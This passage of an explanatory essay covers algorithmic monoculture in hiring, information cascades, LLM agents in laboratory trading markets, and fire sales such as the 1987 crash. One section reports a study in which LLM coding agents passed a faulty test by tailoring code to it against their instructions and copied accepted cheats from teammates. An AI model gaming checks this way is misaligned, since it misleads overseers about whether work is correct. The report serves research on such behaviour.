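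When the number of places is fixed, the cutoff is higher under polyculture because an applicant needs only one firm to overrate them. Suppose that applicants' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that there are places for half of them, and that scoring errors are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. Under monoculture, the cutoff is 0.5 and an applicant's chance of a place equals their value. Someone with a value of 0.9 misses out one time in ten, and someone with a value of 0.4 gets a place four times in ten. If a very large number of firms judge separately, without sharing information, nearly everyone receives at least one score that is almost 0.5 too high. The cutoff then rises to about 1, and the places go almost entirely to the better half of applicants, those with values above 0.5.

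This works only if everyone's luckiest error is about the same size, which happens when very large errors are rare enough. If a few errors are enormous, the places go to the people who got them. Peng and Garg (2024) prove in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* that with such long-tailed errors, a large polyculture fills its places at random.

Peng and Garg also tested the first result on census-type data from Texas, where five simulated firms tried to pick people with high incomes. They trained 45 simple models, each on a different pair of facts about a person, kept the 20 most accurate, and drew 50 sets of five models with similar accuracy. In 47 of the 50 sets, firms that each used a different model chose better than firms that all shared one, whichever of the five they shared. In California this happened in only 19 sets, although in 44 the firms with different models beat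 the average result from sharing one. The models in each set had learned from the same people by the same method, so using different models can evidently help even when their errors are not fully independent.

Applicants have reasons to prefer monoculture. In the theoretical model, anyone who gets a place gets their first choice, because a score that clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them. Under polyculture, many settle for a firm they like less. The main losers from monoculture are good applicants whom the one algorithm underrates. Monoculture makes some applicants both more likely to get their first choice and more likely to get nothing. Sending more applications helps under polyculture but not under monoculture, and this advantage tends to go to people with money. Peng and Garg note that US students who sent 15 or more college applications through the Common App were 2.5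 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

The effect can also differ between social groups. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2022), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, find that when colleges' rankings of one group become more correlated, more applicants overall get their first choice, but members of that group are more likely to end up with no place. This can happen even if each college ranks the groups fairly. When one college rejects an applicant, the next is more likely to rank them differently if they belong to the other group.

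### Combining many algorithms into one

Hedden and Raghavan agree that polyculture has an advantage in information, but reply that developers can combine the many algorithms into one, for instance by averaging their scores. This combination, called an ensemble, can always match the polyculture, since it could simulate the separate algorithms and copy their decisions. It can also do better, because an average draws on everything the firms collectively know, while each hire in a polyculture draws on only a small part of it.

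They simulated this with 1,000 candidates and errors typically half as large as the differences in true value. The ensemble hired the best people for every number of firms they tried. The polyculture was close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did noticeably worse.

Hedden and Raghavan's second informational objection is about exploration, and they consider it perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. For example, diners might always go to whichever of two restaurants has the better record. If the better restaurant has a few bad nights early on, diners who all share one record stop going and never find out that it was better. If several groups keep separate records, one of them may well stay with the better restaurant. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, separate records identify the better option more often than a shared one.

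They also explain why the problem may be milder in practice. Large platforms such as Google and Netflix deliberately show some results that they rate lower, to learn about them. Varied tastes and a few users who like to take risks have the same effect. Hiring forces some exploration too, because firms cannot all employ the same person. But when they simulated repeated hiring from a pool of 100 candidates, polyculture still did better than an ordinary shared algorithm. An ensemble that pooled everyone's initial information made much better hires than either, and it left society about as well informed about who the best candidates were as polyculture did.

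Building the ensemble is difficult. Hedden and Raghavan concede that it may mean repeating the work of every decision-maker. One firm might give candidates a personality test and another might read their social media. A central developer who already has one of these sources may find that the other adds too little to justify its cost. To include the judgement of hiring managers, the developer would have to ask every manager about every candidate, which defeats the purpose of automating the decision. Rival firms also have little reason to share information that gives them an advantage. And combining systems that already make the same mistakes helps little, as Kohli's nine judges show.

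Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help, because when every firm relies on the same algorithm, a firm that finds new information can hire the good people the others overlook. This is reasonable when the shared algorithm misses a lot, but it fails in the numerical example above, where a firm's result falls from 1.239 to 1.227 if it alone gives up the shared ranking. Market rules may also matter. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, where prices, capacities and ratings responded to the agents' choices, the agents agreed to an extreme degree on the first day. Whether they kept agreeing depended on the market's institutions, not on the mix of models.

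### The case for consistency

The models of Kleinberg and Raghavan and of Peng and Garg overstate the benefits of separate judgement because they assume that its errors are independent, but people's errors are correlated. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers overestimate attractive candidates and underestimate those who speak with a non-native accent. Asking more managers does not remove a prejudice they all share.

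Errors that people do not share cancel out in a vote and can partly cancel out in a large job market, but a patient who sees one doctor gets only that doctor's judgement. Two patients with the same symptoms may receive different diagnoses because they saw different doctors. If doctors who are right 70% of the time all switch to a model that is right 80% of the time, wrong diagnoses fall from 30 to 20 per 100 patients. However, patients who relied on second opinions are worse off, because those opinions now come from the same model.

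For decisions that stand alone, sharing an algorithm helps whenever it is more accurate than the judgement it replaces. If it is only equally accurate, sharing it makes no difference to the average patient, but it does to a hospital or an insurer that has to deal with many errors at once.

Where a group combines its judgements, the shared system needs a larger lead. In Karge's model, a single system with 80% accuracy outperforms five judges with 70% accuracy once the correlation between the judges' errors passes about 0.09. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts the usual correlation between human forecasters above that threshold, at 0.1 to 0.3. But a system with 72% accuracy would still do worse than the five judges at a correlation of 0.25. The danger is greatest when the shared system is only slightly better than people whose errors are mostly independent, and when those people vote, check each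 other's work or compete for the same candidates. Even when firms hire less well as a result, many applicants may benefit because they are more likely to get the job they wanted most.

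## What happened when many employers screened applicants with one vendor's models?

In Peng and Garg's model, a single score determines whether an applicant gets offers from every firm or from none. Critics of monoculture worry most about the applicants who get none. They use the term outcome homogenisation when every decision-maker gives the same person the same result, usually a rejection. The writer Cathy O'Neil described a job seeker, Kyle Behm, who was rejected repeatedly and eventually learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan recount that the algorithm had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. His case doesn't show how common this is, and until 2026 nobody had measured it among real job seekers on a large scale.

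### Earlier tests

In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which says that if decision-makers build their systems from the same parts, such as training data or a foundation model, more people will fail with all of them. To test it, they trained some groups of models on the same records and others on separate samples from the same population. The models that shared records usually failed the same individuals more often, but a check of accuracy alone would have missed this because both kinds of group had almost the same error rates. In a test on photographs of faces, however, models built on a shared foundation model failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch, contrary to the hypothesis. The researchers suspect that the foundation model's much broader training kept the models built on it from picking up the quirks of one set of photographs.

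In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues studied nine commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They compared three systems at a time on eleven datasets of text, images and speech. On every dataset, all three failed together more often than independent errors would predict. For one set of spoken commands, the systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9%. Upgrades were less likely to fix these shared failures than other errors. When one system improved, cases that both of the others had got wrong made up 27% of its earlier errors but only 10% of its newly correct answers.

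Toups and colleagues deliberately chose independence as their baseline because a case can be hard for one kind of judge and easy for another. They had no trouble, for example, labelling the faces that all three systems misread. Jo and colleagues later criticised this baseline for ignoring how hard each case is. Humans also fail on the same cases as each other. On images of skin conditions, the verdicts of two dermatologists coincided even more than those of three models. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), Toups adds that the team could not say how the failures affected people because it did not know where customers used the commercial systems.

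### One vendor, 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) followed real applicants from one employer to the next. The hiring company pymetrics provided its records from December 2018 to December 2022, under an agreement that gave it no veto over the findings. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, just over half of which had annual revenues above $5 billion.

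Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 short online games, which measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. In one, as Sarah Bana explains in Smith's *Q&A* (2026), the player pops balloons. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 of the employer's current staff played from how random people in its database played. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and anyone above 0.5 got a recommendation. On average, 58.2% of applications received one. The researchers treat the other 41.8% as rejections because the average position drew 2,404 applications, so a recruiter was unlikely to look at those without a recommendation.

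The researchers found 42 models that more than one company used, and 142 pairs of employers shared a model. Few applicants encountered the same model at two companies, but those who did got the same score both times, perhaps without knowing it.

Far more of them had the same performance judged by different models. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics stored each applicant's results and reused them for 330 days. One poor performance could therefore count against an applicant in several applications, even though the models might disagree about it.

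### More rejection than chance predicts

To work out how many people would get no recommendations if the decisions were unrelated, the researchers multiplied together the rejection rates of the positions each person had applied to.

If each position independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people with four applications would get no recommendation (0.418⁴). The actual share was 10%, which is about 3,600 of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, instead of 1,100. Among the 522 people with ten applications, about 20 (4%) got no recommendation, although the same calculation predicts none. The study's baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, so it differs somewhat from these figures, but the observed rate was significantly above that baseline for every number of applications.

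They then ran the same comparison on an earlier experiment, in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 applications with made-up résumés to 108 large US companies. They counted an application as rejected if the employer did not call back. The results were close to what would be expected if the companies' decisions were independent of one another.

| Share of applicants with no success | Expected if independent | Observed |
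| --- | --- | --- |
| pymetrics, 4 applications | about 3% | 10% |
| pymetrics, 10 applications | about 0.02% | 4% |
| Made-up résumés, 4 applications | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| Made-up résumés, 10 applications | 6.4% | 3.2% |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, presents the contrast as a sign that market concentration matters. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and his co-authors designed their résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and any screening that can tell them apart will reject some people repeatedly. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and half are weak, and each employer rejects 20% of the strong ones and 64% of the weak ones. The overall rejection rate is 42%, close to that of pymetrics. Even if the employers judge each person independently, 8.5% of people who apply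 to four of them will be rejected by all four, nearly three times what the baseline predicts. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicant quality, so they cannot say how much of the excess comes from the shared vendor and how much from real differences between people.

There may also be a selection effect. People who find a job tend to stop applying, so those with many applications probably include a disproportionate number whom employers kept rejecting. That would push the observed rate above the baseline even if every decision were independent. The made-up résumés could not have this effect because the economists decided how many to send.

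### Scoring the same people with every model

A simulation avoids the selection effect because an algorithm can score people for jobs they never applied for. Pymetrics agreed to run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939 of them. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models, or about one in ten. Whether someone was rejected every time therefore depended on where they applied as well as on how they had played the assessment games.

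Because nobody applies for 495 kinds of job, the researchers also ran a more realistic test. They gave each person a set of models made up of those that had actually scored them and any others that shared at least one applicant with those models. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. They then drew a given number of models at random from each person's set. The share of people rejected by every model drawn fell below 0.1% only at 25 applications, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

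The 0.1% is an average, so 25 applications would not protect everyone equally. An applicant recommended by only 52 of the 495 models who applied to 25 of them at random would still have about a 6% chance of being rejected by all 25. A recommendation only put an application in front of a recruiter. In practice, 84% of applicants applied to only one position through pymetrics, though many presumably also applied to employers that did not use it.

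The study also found racial disparities. In 10.6% of the positions with enough data, the models recommended Black applicants at less than four fifths of the rate of the most favoured group, a gap that can prompt an investigation under US discrimination rules. Of all applications from Black applicants, 25.87% went to such positions, while the figure for Asian applicants was 14.74%. An earlier analysis by pymetrics found no such gap because it pooled all the positions. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

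### Does anyone lose a job?

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that repeated rejection is a reason to oppose monoculture. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whichever algorithms employers use, as Peng and Garg had also pointed out. Polyculture seems to put more people in work only if one assumes that each firm hires everybody above a set score, because the number of jobs is then higher under polyculture.

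The pymetrics models did use a set score, so this objection applies to them directly. If 1,000 people each apply to four positions, they receive about 2,330 recommendations in total at the average rate, whether or not the decisions are related. If the decisions are unrelated, about 30 people get no recommendations. At the rate in the data, about 100 get none, because the recommendations are spread less evenly. If the employers still fill the same vacancies, about 70 more people have missed the chance of a recruiter's attention, but the number of people in work has not changed.

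Researchers disagree about how much that chance is worth. Kathleen Creel, who worked on all three empirical studies above, holds that an applicant has had an opportunity only if a human considers the application. In her view, people whom a shared algorithm screens out everywhere could reasonably reject the whole system, provided that an alternative that imposes little burden (she favours some randomisation) would reduce such exclusion and not merely move it to others. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the title when the season began. They concede that an interview can give someone practice and confidence, but they think human consideration is often worth little to a person who doesn't get the job and may never learn that anyone read the application.

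Who ends up jobless matters even if the number of jobless people stays the same. A single algorithm seems much more likely to be biased against some group than 90 separate ones all are. Hedden and Raghavan respond with an example of 100 candidates and 90 firms with one job each. Under a shared ranking, the bottom ten candidates get no job. Under separate rankings, a candidate can come second on every list and get no job, because each firm prefers somebody else. Separate algorithms can therefore shut out a group that none of them ranks at the bottom. Which system is riskier depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If all of them place some group last, sharing one is worse, and if none does, using separate ones may be. The pymetrics models were far from the first case. Taken together, they recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, with larger gaps at particular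 positions.

Monoculture might also leave the same people without work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm accounts for new credentials and recent performance, so the people at the bottom of a shared ranking will change. Separate rankings can produce more rigid outcomes. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, the firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire C and A, and B is out of work again.

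For up to 330 days at a time, a new qualification did not change an applicant's stored pymetrics results. That is fairly close to a monoculture that judges people only on traits they cannot change, which Hedden and Raghavan regard as a caricature, so the records count against them on this point. Bommasani and colleagues also cite research in which long unemployment lowered people's chances of later interviews. If so, concentrating rejections on fewer people could do lasting harm even with a fixed number of jobs. The pymetrics records do not show how long anyone was out of work, so they cannot establish that this happened.

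The pymetrics records cannot show whether the number of jobs really stays fixed. Hedden and Raghavan allow one exception, since firms may all pursue the same candidates and some may hire nobody. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) points to older economic research on such coordination failures. Detecting them would require knowing which vacancies went unfilled, but the records contain nothing after the recommendation. Employers also used the recommendations in different ways, and some sorted applicants into five tiers instead of two.

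### From games to language models

The records end in December 2022, before LLMs became common in hiring, and they come from one vendor with an unusual method. LLMs that read résumés could produce more shared rejection, because many employers might use the same LLM with little adjustment, whereas each pymetrics model learned from one employer's own staff. They could also produce less, because applicants can rewrite a résumé between applications but could not change their stored game results.

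The early evidence on LLMs comes from tests and simulations, such as Kim and colleagues' simulated job market. *Monocultural Biases* finds that LLMs' biases are correlated, so members of some groups are more likely than others to be excluded by every employer. Discrimination by employers has varied more from firm to firm. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2022 that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in one large study of interview decisions. An applicant who faced bias at one of those firms had a fair chance of facing less at the next, but would not if both firms relied on LLMs with the same bias.

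## Do AI agents follow the crowd?

None of the explanations for the repeated rejections in the pymetrics records requires one employer to watch another. In markets, traders watch each other constantly, so their decisions can also coincide because they copy. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) found that people who sensibly learn from earlier decisions end up herding, and that the outcome is worse than it could be. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) described the point at which this happens as an information cascade, where each person does best to follow those who went before, regardless of their own information.

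Suppose investors decide one after another whether to buy into a company at a fixed price. The company is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and each investor has a private tip that is right two times in three. They can see earlier investors' decisions but not their tips, and they flip a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced.

The first investor has only one tip to go on and follows it. The second can work out the first tip from the first investor's decision. If the second tip agrees with the first, the second investor makes the same decision as the first. If it disagrees, the two tips cancel out and the second investor decides by coin toss.

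Now suppose both have bought. The third investor knows that the first tip was good and that the second probably was, although the second investor may have had a bad tip and bought on a coin flip. The probability of two purchases is 5/9 (2/3 × 5/6) if the company is sound and 2/9 (1/3 × 2/3) if it is unsound, so the purchases favour soundness by 5 to 2. A bad tip halves those odds to 5 to 4, which still favours buying, so the third investor buys whatever the tip was. The fourth realises that the third would have bought anyway, learns nothing from that purchase and buys too, as does everyone afterwards.

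The same thing happens in reverse if the first two investors both decline. If they differ, their decisions cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. Each pair sets off a cascade towards the right choice with probability 5/9 and towards the wrong one with probability 2/9. The crowd therefore ends up wrong in 2 cases out of 7, or about 29% of the time, which is only slightly better than the 33% for a single investor with one tip. If 101 such investors voted according to their own tips, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times.

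A cascade also breaks easily because it contains so little information. The thousandth investor may see 999 purchases, but the odds in favour of the company are still only 5 to 2. Suppose a newspaper publishes one unfavourable report, no more reliable than a private tip. The odds fall to 5 to 4, and the next investor with a bad tip faces odds of 5 to 8 and doesn't invest. Bikhchandani and colleagues used cascades to explain why mass behaviour can be uniform and fragile.

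### Why prices should stop a cascade

Real prices do change, and Romano notes in *Informational cascades in financial economics* that one might expect this to remove the tendency to herd. Once a price has adjusted to a trade, it already includes whatever the trade revealed.

Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky analysed herding among traders in 1998. In a version of their model used in laboratory experiments, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A dealer, called the market maker, always sets the price at the asset's expected value given the trades so far. The price starts at 50, rises to 70 after one purchase and reaches 84 after two. After both purchases, a third trader with a bad signal values the asset at 70 and sells, while one with a good signal values it at 93 and buys. Each trader therefore follows their own signal, so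 every trade reveals new information and no cascade can start.

Herding returns if traders know something that the market maker does not. Suppose the asset is worth 50 unless news has changed its value, which the market maker thinks is only 15% likely. Without news, all trades are random. The market maker therefore treats most purchases as noise, and two of them raise the price only to 58. An informed trader knows that there has been news, so he treats the purchases as much stronger evidence that the value has risen. Even with a bad signal, he values the asset at about 69 and should buy. But the price keeps rising slowly, and may eventually get high enough for private signals to matter again.

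David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein (1990) pointed to a separate motive, reputation. A fund manager who loses money looks unlucky rather than incompetent if everybody else lost money too. Managers may therefore follow the crowd even when it seems to be wrong, and even when prices adjust correctly. An AI agent has no career to protect, but the person who chooses it does. Buying the same model as every competitor gives that person some protection from blame if it fails, so reputation could make firms' systems more alike even if the systems never copy each other.

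### AI agents in a laboratory market

In a study published in 2009, Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino tested the theory on 32 finance professionals in London, who traded in groups of eight. Before each trade, all of them stated what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one, and a computer then picked one of them to trade. This showed whether their private information affected their decisions.

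Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated the experiment at the Federal Reserve with LLMs in place of the professionals. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, all of which are now well behind the best models. The agents received nearly the same instructions as the professionals, along with a list of past trades and a record of their own earlier decisions and reasons. The experiment had two markets, one in which everyone knew there had been news and one in which the market maker was unsure whether there had been any.

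| Share of decisions | People, news certain | AI, news certain | People, news uncertain | AI, news uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the private signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, make no trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Trade with the crowd on either signal | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Trade against the crowd on either signal | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
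| Same trade on either signal, with no majority to follow | 5.2% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Never trade | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Do the opposite of the signal | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The AI agents never herded, but the professionals herded in only about one decision in twenty, so AI had little herding to remove. In a revised *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) used simulation to estimate how the professionals' trades split between following the crowd and going against it, because the original results did not give enough detail.

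In the market with uncertain news, following the private signal was often a mistake, although Hansen and Lee call it rational. Herding would have been more profitable in 37% of the AI agents' decisions, but the agents did not herd in any of those cases. In one case, earlier trades included four purchases and one sale, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a bad signal meant a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, so it valued the asset at 30 and decided to sell on that signal. Given the earlier trades, the asset's expected value was 83 even after a bad signal.

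About two thirds of the agents' explanations contained this shortcut, which values the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one and ignores everything else. An LLM's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but here they fit the decisions. They also explain why the agents sometimes traded against the crowd when news was certain. After four sales had driven the price down to 15.52, one agent bought despite a bad signal because its valuation of 30 was above the price and took no account of the other traders' sales. In the market with uncertain news, the price stayed close to 50, usually between 30 and 70, so the same shortcut almost always led agents to follow their signals.

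Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which the price never moved, as in the original cascade theory. Following the crowd would have been best in 38% of decisions, yet the agents followed their own signals more than 99% of the time. An agent that does this gives up some profit, but later traders can infer its signal from its trades, which they can't do in a cascade.

Telling some agents to act as professional traders trained to maximise their firm's profits, and others to act as perfectly rational investors, did little to change how they traded. The value of the experimental currency also made little difference, whether it was worthless or worth a million pounds a unit.

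The agents did herd when the prompt told them that it was now optimal to "follow the herd" and buy or sell regardless of the signal. In the market with uncertain news, they then herded in 47% of decisions, although herding was optimal in 82%, and their average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15 units. This shows that many of the agents would follow advice to herd, but it is weak evidence about whether they would discover the strategy themselves. Outside a laboratory, nobody can reliably tell them when herding will be profitable. A firm could still train its agents on past profits and unintentionally teach them to follow trends.

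In the 2026 revision, Hansen and Lee used the behaviour they observed to simulate 100 rounds of trading. When the news was uncertain, prices set by agents that had received the advice typically reached the right value faster than prices set by other agents or by people. But in a few runs the price settled on the wrong value. In three quarters of the runs with these agents, the final price was within 0.13 of the right value, but in the worst run it was off by 99.99. Agents that ignored the crowd were slower but avoided such failures.

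### Acting alike without copying

Agents that ignore the crowd can still all do the same thing if they rely on the same source, such as the false tariff report of April 2025. In the laboratory, each trader received a separate signal, so all eight would be misled together only about one time in 15,000.

In *AI and Financial Stability*, a response to the study at a Dallas Fed conference, Liu questions how well this matches real markets. Almost all the information available to AI is public, so it is unclear what would count as a private signal for an AI trader. Hansen and Lee accept in their revision that traders may use AI to judge whether news is good or bad, which could make their signals more alike and their trades more correlated. Economists call this spurious herding, because the traders seem to be copying each other when they have reached the same conclusion from the same information.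 Funds that hold the same positions and have to sell at the same time can also seem to be copying each other.

Another of Hansen and Lee's tests shows how agents could all misread a signal in the same way without herding. They changed the colours of the signals, which had been white for good and blue for bad. With green for good and red for bad, the agents behaved much as before. With red for good and green for bad, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, buying on bad signals and selling on good ones, even though the instructions explained what the colours meant. Claude 3.7 was largely unaffected, so newer models may be less prone to this particular error.

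Ignoring other traders can sometimes limit the damage from a shared signal. Suppose that, in the market where news is certain, eight traders act on the same favourable report and the market maker mistakes their purchases for eight separate signals. If all eight buy, the price rises to 99.9, although a report that is right 70% of the time justifies a price of only 70. Agents that ignored other traders would stop buying at 70. But if the market maker were unsure about the news, the price would rise so slowly that the first six would buy before it passed 70.

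Averaging the four models hides large differences between them. When news was certain, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions, Claude 3.7 in 71%, Nova Pro in 38% and Claude 3.5 in 37%, so the average of 61% describes none of them well. The gap was even wider among agents advised to herd. When news was uncertain, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 agents given this advice herded in 75% of decisions and Nova Pro agents in none. Hansen and Lee say they averaged the results to represent several models in one figure, and that they do not assume the models' errors cancel out.

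An average also cannot show whether agents with the same information would act alike. When the news was uncertain, three of the four models followed their signals every time, so any two of their agents with the same signal would have made the same trade. The professionals disagreed about what to do with a signal. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI might make reactions to news more varied. That is plausible if traders have different information, but if they have the same information, agents this consistent would react more uniformly than people.

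Liu accepts the experimental result but offers a simpler explanation. AI companies pay professionals to teach their models about finance, and those professionals may have taught the models not to herd. If so, the behaviour might change with the next round of training. Liu also points out that the human results date from before 2009 and that today's professionals may trade differently.

### When agents do copy each other

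AI agents copy each other readily in some other settings. Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) had pairs of LLM agents repeatedly choose a name from a list and rewarded them if their choices matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, yet whole groups settled on a single name. Groups could also develop a strong preference for one name when the agents had none individually. But this experiment rewarded agreement, whereas a trader earns nothing extra for matching other traders.

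*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents would also copy forbidden behaviour. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. Vaid forbade them to tailor code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible. In the first experiment, only 7% of agents working alone cheated. These agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model Vaid used in 14 of the 17 experiments.

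Vaid then put agents in teams that could read a shared record of their members' code from the previous round. Of those who saw a cheat that the automated check had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
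| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The starting figure for gpt-5.6-luna was probably high because a sentence in the instructions told agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In another experiment, adding only that sentence raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 to 30 out of 68. Some of the cheating therefore came from agents responding in the same way to the same instruction, before they had anyone to copy.

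Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission to cheat and a method for doing it. When only the label was changed, to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, the share of agents copying it fell from 96% to 68%. This drop supports the permission explanation, and having a method would account for why so many still copied. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Even the rejected cheats showed agents how to pass a test that honest code could not pass.

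According to Bikhchandani, a little contrary information should end a cascade, but in Vaid's experiments this depended on timing. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the check had already accepted it. Vaid also tested networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. After one cheat was planted, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings kept the final figure to 12%. But when Vaid gave some of the networks a different problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

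The agents' behaviour also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But not all Claude models are as resistant, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier one copied such cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

Copying is harder to identify outside an experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a 2026 case in which misconduct seemed to spread among OpenAI agents through a message board. The agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have encouraged what many were inclined to do anyway.

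Hansen and Lee's trading agents ignored the crowd even when following it would have been profitable, while most of Vaid's coding agents copied others in doing something their instructions forbade. Vaid's models were mostly a year or more newer, but the tasks also differed. The trading agents saw only a list of purchases and sales, and each could get an answer without it by doing a simple sum. The coding agents saw complete, working code, often labelled as accepted, and their own honest attempts were bound to fail. Trading agents that could read one another's strategies and see which had made money would be in a much more similar position to the coding agents, so Hansen and Lee's laboratory market offers little assurance that they would keep to their own judgement.

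## What happened when traders with similar strategies sold at the same time?

The traders in Hansen and Lee's laboratory market could always decline to trade. Real traders sometimes have to sell, because they have borrowed money or follow a rule that requires it. If many of them hold the same assets, one forced sale can lead to the next, even if nobody copies anybody else and everyone values the assets correctly.

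### How one loss spreads

Suppose a fund has £20 million of its own capital and borrows £80 million to buy £100 million of shares. Its lender limits the value of the shares to five times the fund's capital. If the share price falls by 2%, the fund has £98 million of shares and £18 million of capital. It may now hold only £90 million of shares, so it must sell £8 million.

The sale lowers the price further. How far depends on liquidity, the ease with which traders can buy or sell an asset without moving its price much. Say that selling £100 million of these shares lowers the price by 1%. If only one fund has to sell, the extra fall is less than 0.1%. But other funds with the same shares and the same limit must sell too, and each round of sales reduces everyone's capital again. The outcome depends on how many such funds there are:

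| Number of identical funds | Total fall in price | Shares each fund has left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.1% | £90 million |
| 10 | 3.2% | £85 million |
| 30 | 14% | £45 million |

Each round of sales compares with the previous one as follows, where leverage is the value of a fund's assets divided by its capital:

next round / this round = (leverage − 1) × total holdings × price fall per pound sold

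After the first sales, ten funds hold £900 million of shares, so the ratio is 4 × 900 × 0.0001 = 0.36 and the selling soon dies out. For thirty funds, the ratio is 1.08, so the second round of sales is larger than the first. Later rounds shrink only because the funds have fewer shares left. Economists call this a fire sale, and they call a position that many traders hold at once a crowded trade. Each fund was within its limit and, judged alone, looked equally safe in all three cases.

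*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) describes how the borrowing limit can tighten. In its model, traders keep a market liquid by buying when others need to sell, but they must finance part of each purchase, called the margin, with their own capital. The fund above has a margin of 20%. If its lender becomes nervous and raises this to 25%, £18 million of capital supports only £72 million of shares instead of £90 million. Forced sales then make prices more volatile, which gives lenders a reason to raise margins again. Lenders will probably do so if they can't tell a shortage of buyers from bad news, but may not if they know that a price has fallen only for lack of buyers, since they can then expect it to recover. The model also explains why liquidity can disappear suddenly from many markets at once, since traders who are short of capital cut back everywhere.

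### October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies' shares, fell by 22.6%. Its largest one-day fall in the crash of 1929 had been 12.8%.

Many pension funds were using a strategy called portfolio insurance, which was a trading rule rather than an insurance contract. A computer model calculated how to split a portfolio between shares and cash at each level of the market. The fund moved towards cash as prices fell and back into shares as they rose. This was meant to limit losses without paying for put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price. Most portfolio insurers traded index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than the shares themselves.

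Portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares as the market fell, was reasonable for a single fund. According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the 1987 crash under Nicholas Brady, a typical model required selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall in the market. A fund with $100 million of shares could sell $20 million without anyone noticing. But between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares were under portfolio insurance, so a 10% fall required sales of at least $12 billion. The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity", in which each investor counted on buyers who could not absorb everyone's sales at once. The strategy had also encouraged pension funds to put more money into shares while the market was rising, because they expected to get out quickly. Carlson (2007) notes in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*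 that a *Wall Street Journal* article had warned a week before the crash that the strategy "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

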